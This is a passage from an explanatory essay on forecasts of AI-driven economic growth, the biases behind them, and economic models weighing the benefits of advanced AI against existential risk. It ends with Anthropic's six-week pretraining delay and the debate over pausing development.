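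This is evidence against the joke, but not against wishful thinking in general, because someone who moved every date ten years earlier out of hope would not necessarily produce such a cluster. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Katja Grace (2016) of the research group AI Impacts traced that finding to an error in their analysis.

The forecasts of people who fear powerful AI are a better test of wishful thinking. If people expected whatever they wanted, those who dread powerful AI would expect it later than others. But in the adversarial collaboration, the worried group expected AI to become the dominant force about 400 years sooner than the sceptics did. Wishful thinking therefore does not generally explain optimism about AI's capabilities well. It could still explain some optimism about AI's effects, such as confidence that AI will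 cure most diseases and that everyone will be able to afford the cures.

### Money, career and surroundings

People who work in AI also have financial reasons to believe in it, because high expectations help companies raise money. May thinks most AI leaders are sincere but have come to believe their own publicity (*Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*). He adds that writers and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens have the opposite incentive and often accept weak arguments against it.

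Marc Andreessen, himself a major investor in AI, makes a similar accusation against people who warn of its dangers. *Making AI Inevitable* reports his claim that some are company bosses who want regulation to protect them from new competitors. If self-interest can explain both hopeful and frightening forecasts, it does little to show which are wrong. It also doesn't explain why the median employee of an AI company forecasts growth of only 2.5 percent.

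Selection may matter more than money. Someone who already thinks AI will transform the world has a good reason to work on it, so the belief can come before the job. Selection also affects surveys. In the adversarial collaboration, neither the worried participants nor the sceptics were typical of AI researchers or economists. The worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who had earned that title mostly on questions about the near future, where assuming little change is often a good strategy.

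Moll and Imas mainly blame people's surroundings for unrealistic growth forecasts. Someone who sees AI transform their own work, such as an engineer whose company now produces three times as much software, may assume that the rest of the economy is changing just as fast. But software is only about 2 percent of US GDP, so tripling all of it would add about 4 percent to GDP, even if the extra software were as valuable as the old. Moll and Imas also suspect that some people are swayed by the elegance of the mathematics in growth theory.

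Economists also draw on their surroundings. Chad Jones uses the example of an economist to show that faster computers do not make people proportionally more productive.

### The sceptics' anchor

Sceptics usually start from the long record of 2 percent growth in the United States. That familiar number could pull their estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Clancy relies on the 2 percent record, while Besiroglu starts from the much longer history in which growth sped up.

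Clancy justifies his anchor with an example in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks every year and the researchers they replace move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets about 1 percent more people. If new ideas also become harder to find, so that each task needs 1 percent more work every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. In this account, AI raises growth only if automation speeds up or becomes complete. Besiroglu expects it to speed up, because companies can add computing power much faster than they could redesign factories in the past.

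The United States has had about 14 decades of 2 percent growth without an explosion. That record is good evidence against an explosion in the next decade, but it does not justify near-certainty. A simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. With no explosions in 14 decades, the result is 1 ÷ 16, or about 6 percent, for the next decade. The calculation uses no information about AI, so someone who puts the chance far lower needs a further argument, such as weak links or slow diffusion.

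Professional caution may also keep forecasts low. Wrongly predicting 20 percent growth would embarrass an economist more than wrongly predicting 2 percent, a mistake many colleagues would share. Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. Ferguson (2026), a technology investor with his own interest in the matter, argues in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* that young technologists expect too much from AI and that mainstream economists have tunnel vision.

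### How well have people forecast AI so far?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to be resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
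| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters were still too cautious.

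The pattern continued in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. The median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, about 14 months after the survey closed.

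Some panellists gave low probabilities because of the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Others doubted AI itself. They thought the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce, and several noted that it solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that tier, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

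The most hopeful quarter of the experts had given at least a 50 percent chance of success by 2030, and the least hopeful quarter had given 10 percent or less. After the success, Bayes' rule implies that someone who had trusted these two groups equally should trust the hopeful one at least five times as much on similar questions. One surprise still does not prove that a 10 percent forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen.

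Forecasts of growth do not automatically deserve the same trust. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about technologies that companies have to build in large numbers. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These forecasts were not about AI, but their errors fit the view that physical industries change more slowly than software.

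Predictions of unlimited progress have a poor record. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and concluded that technological progress would approach infinity by 2025. More recently, Hinton overestimated the economic effects of a real advance when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

Accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Most individual forecasters did no better than formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who doubts fast growth because they expect AI's abilities to stall. It is much less relevant to the doubts of Moll and Imas, who expect those abilities to keep growing rapidly.

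### When a motive matters

An argument is sound if its facts are right and its conclusion follows from them, whether the person making it is hopeful, frightened or paid. Anyone can examine Acemoglu's assumption about computing prices without knowing his temperament. Anthropic gains publicity from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer has checked its steps, so the company's interest is irrelevant to whether the proof is correct.

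Motives matter when people have to rely on a forecaster's word. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict fast growth with 90 percent probability if it were coming, and with 75 percent probability if it were not. The prediction is then only 1.2 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.75) if fast growth is coming as if it is not, so it should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of fast growth from 20 percent to about 23 percent. The same calculation applies to an economist who would predict slow growth almost regardless of the evidence.

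Readers can check many claims about AI only in part. They can check METR's reasoning about the pace of progress at Anthropic, for example, but for the redacted figures they have to trust METR and Anthropic, which benefits from seeming to be ahead.

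## Whether escaping stagnation is worth the risks of advanced AI

The last premise of the argument is that the gains from advanced AI justify its dangers. The worst danger is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Estimates of its probability range from a fraction of a percent to near-certainty, which is too wide a range to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Economists and philosophers therefore ask how large a risk would be worth taking for a given benefit.

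### Is stagnation dangerous in itself?

Supporters of fast progress often reply that the alternative is not safe either. Thiel argues that without growth, politics becomes a zero-sum fight, because politicians can no longer give one group more without taking from another. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a similar danger among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire.

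Thiel's argument works only if the gains from AI reach the groups that would otherwise fight. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers as a group gain nothing from AI, so politics could look zero-sum to them even during a boom.

William MacAskill worries that stagnation would leave humanity exposed to dangerous technology. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay put. A society that stopped progressing would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer viruses, but would never develop better defences against them. The argument depends on such defences being possible, and on people developing them before they invent something worse. AI is a difficult case because it could be one of those defences or a worse danger.

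### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his economic model, faster growth raises the risk at first but shortens this period.

Whether faster progress is safer depends on the kind of risk. Goff (2025) explains that a state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, while a transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. If there are only state risks, faster progress is safer because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level. Stagnation is then the worst case, since even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues forever.

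Transition risks complicate this. Doubling the pace of invention halves the time the danger lasts, so the total risk stays the same if the yearly risk also doubles. If the yearly risk more than doubles, the total transition risk rises (later version of the model, quoted in *Strategy*, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the dangerous period ends once technology has doubled, and the state risk is 0.5 percent a year until then. Suppose also that the transition risk is 0.1 percent a year when technology grows 2 percent a year, and quadruples each time the growth rate doubles.

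| Growth per year | Years of danger | Chance of catastrophe from state risk alone | Chance with both risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No end | Certain eventually | Certain eventually |
| 1% | 70 | 29% | 31% |
| 2% | 35 | 16% | 19% |
| 5% | 14 | 7% | 15% |
| 10% | 7 | 4% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1% | 46% |

On these assumptions, a society growing by 2 percent a year would be safer at 5 percent but much less safe at 30 percent. The argument therefore supports ending stagnation more strongly than it supports explosive growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

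Aschenbrenner and Trammell's other reason for expecting growth to reduce risk is that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In the 2024 version of *Existential risk and growth*, they acknowledge that acceleration could increase total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself is dangerous enough. Rivalry is one way policy could fail. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Competition between AI companies creates a similar pressure.

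The model also treats technology as one quantity that grows faster or slower, but governments can speed up some technologies and hold back others, an approach called differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be valuable if transformative AI is near. For example, a country could fund faster vaccine production before it allows AI that can design viruses.

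### The lives lost while waiting

Another argument for speed is that people will die during any delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a risky operation or live with a condition that will eventually be fatal.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would bring medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy if:

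(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

Life expectancy would be the same with or without advanced AI if the chance of it killing everyone were 97 percent. Bostrom does not recommend taking that large a risk, and the break-even point depends almost entirely on his assumption that life expectancy with advanced AI would be 1,400 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even point would be 33 percent. Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long.

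Bostrom uses more detailed models to estimate how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to test, so in many of his scenarios it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

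These delays may be too short, because Bostrom's basic model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, 1 in 40. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent and a year of safety research cuts it by a tenth, to 18 percent. The chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of 2.5 percent. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, so waiting gains nothing. In reality, most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. At that rate, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7 percent, which would take roughly ten years.

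Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Critics in the online discussion of the paper object that adding up years of life leaves out other things people value, and they expect others to quote the results as a general case for haste. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse counting only people alive now, but considers it one part of a more plausible moral view.

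### How much risk is extra income worth?

Faster growth would mainly bring people more income, which is harder to compare with the risk of death. Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024, imagines AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile if:

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

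Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, or roughly six times consumption. Multiplying a yearly risk of 1 percent by six gives 6 percent, which is low enough that society should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the result would be 12 percent, and society should not use it at all.

How long to continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people become richer, another $1,000 matters less to them compared with staying alive. A year of life therefore becomes worth a larger multiple of consumption, and in the 1 percent case society should stop when that multiple reaches ten.

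Economists describe this loss of value with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, and today's consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes:

well-being = 7 − 1 ÷ consumption

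"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk", a paper by the economist Charles Jones, models a society that can use AI to grow 10 percent a year, at a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. In one version of the model, extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, which is 6 today on the model's scale and stays below 7 however rich people become. Under these assumptions, society does best to stop using the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 percent.

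Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting gains. Without AI, income would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half as many deaths | Infinite income and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
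| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

How much risk is worth taking depends on gamma, which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If gamma is 1 or less, infinite income justifies any risk short of certain extinction. The economist Charles Jones finds this unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher gamma. With gamma at 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk.

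In his formula, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite income is higher if income would never grow without AI. It rises from 7.1 to 14 percent when gamma is 2, and from 2.6 to 7.7 percent when gamma is 3. Stagnation strengthens the case for taking a risk because, with ordinary growth, people would eventually get much of the same gain without AI. But it does not justify a risk as large as many AI researchers fear.

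### Why longer life changes the answer

Medical advances raise the acceptable risk far more than income does. In the table's last two columns, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of healthy life lose their value more slowly than extra cars do, and Jones measures longer life and the risk of extinction in the same units.

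In his model, the future loses value at 2 percent a year, half because people care less about later years and half because they may die. The future is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of today's well-being. With half as many deaths it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Longer life alone would therefore justify the gamble if:

(1 − chance of extinction) × 67 > 50

This is true for any risk below 25 percent.

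Jones's and Bostrom's results both depend on medical gains that people could not get more safely. Clinical trials could delay those gains by many years even if AI discovered the drugs quickly. If specialised AI could find the same cures, those cures would not be a reason to build superintelligence.

### What a year of delay would cost

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), a later paper by Jones, turns the problem around and asks what safety is worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

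0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That exceeds US GDP per person, which is about $87,000. This alone doesn't justify spending a year's income on AI safety, because nobody knows how much risk the money would remove. But spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,700 per person, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by as little as 0.09 percentage points.

Delaying AI is another way to make it safer. In Jones's first model, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total risk of extinction by more than one-sixth of the extra growth that AI would bring. The last row of the table below also includes the lives that AI medicine would have saved during that year, about 0.4 percent of the population.

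| What AI would bring, compared with 2% growth | Risk reduction that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2.1% growth | 0.02 percentage points |
| 4.5% growth | 0.4 points |
| 10% growth | 1.3 points |
| 10% growth and half as many deaths | 1.7 points |

People who expect only modest gains from AI therefore have the least reason to worry about delaying it. These figures use today's value of life, so the extra growth would justify less risk as people became richer.

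A delay also need not mean stagnation. If AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, a one-year delay would leave people about 7 percent poorer at any later date than they would otherwise have been, but it would not permanently lower the growth rate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even if growth stayed at 2 percent until then, people would be about a third richer than today, and companies could continue to adopt the AI that already exists. But Bostrom warns that governments might extend a temporary pause indefinitely.

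How much a delay reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, doing safety research and building better models. The main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that AI has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed.

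To keep the risk near 1 percent a month, safety research would have to make the most advanced system 57 times safer. That means halving the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes almost three months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan with a delay of a year or less can meet this limit.

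In the plan of this type that loses customers the least value, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research before it resumes development, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services. A more cautious plan, designed for the case where safety research is less productive, cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the five-year value, including everything they would have received in the first two years. That loss would be well worth accepting if the initial risk were anywhere near 75 percent, but not if it were a tenth of a percent.

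Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* extends Jones's model to include ordinary growth and safety research. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, the results included cases in which a pause was the best choice.

### Future generations and consent

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would take up only 0.001 percent of that time. Someone who cares equally about all generations should accept the delay if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued that, on this view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

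Jones finds that giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent when gamma is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. That figure is so high partly because the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results for longer lives assume that later generations would never discover the life-extending treatments without taking the risk.

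Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses their own operation, whereas an AI company would be taking the risk for everyone, including people who had refused it. The risk can also be worth taking for some people but not for others. Under Jones's formula, with gamma at 2 and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, using the AI is worth the risk for someone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year, but not for anyone who consumes more. Bostrom adds that the old and sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

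Those who control AI may accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that society must have a say and that slower development would allow time for public debate.

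The public has not consented to the risks of advanced AI, which is a reason for public institutions to decide whether to take them, instead of a few companies. The lack of consent does not by itself favour delay, since people dying of incurable diseases have not agreed to wait either.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

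The actual delay to AI progress is probably much shorter, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If AI's medical benefits also came three days later, at most about 500,000 more people would die. With a full six-week delay, the limit would be about 7 million. Both limits assume that AI would otherwise prevent every death from its first day, so the true numbers would be far lower. By the rule in the table above, a three-day delay would be justified even with the largest gains if it reduced the risk by just over 0.01 percentage points.

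Investors did not seem to expect a large loss from the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news could have affected the price. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company would have spent the six weeks refining its existing models anyway.

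Making companies wait before they use each new model to build the next one would slow progress more. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept the policy in place.

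Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development. Amodei opposes a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments seek an international agreement.

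A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then double the risk of disaster, from 20 to 40 percent. But every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all act on that belief, none will stop.
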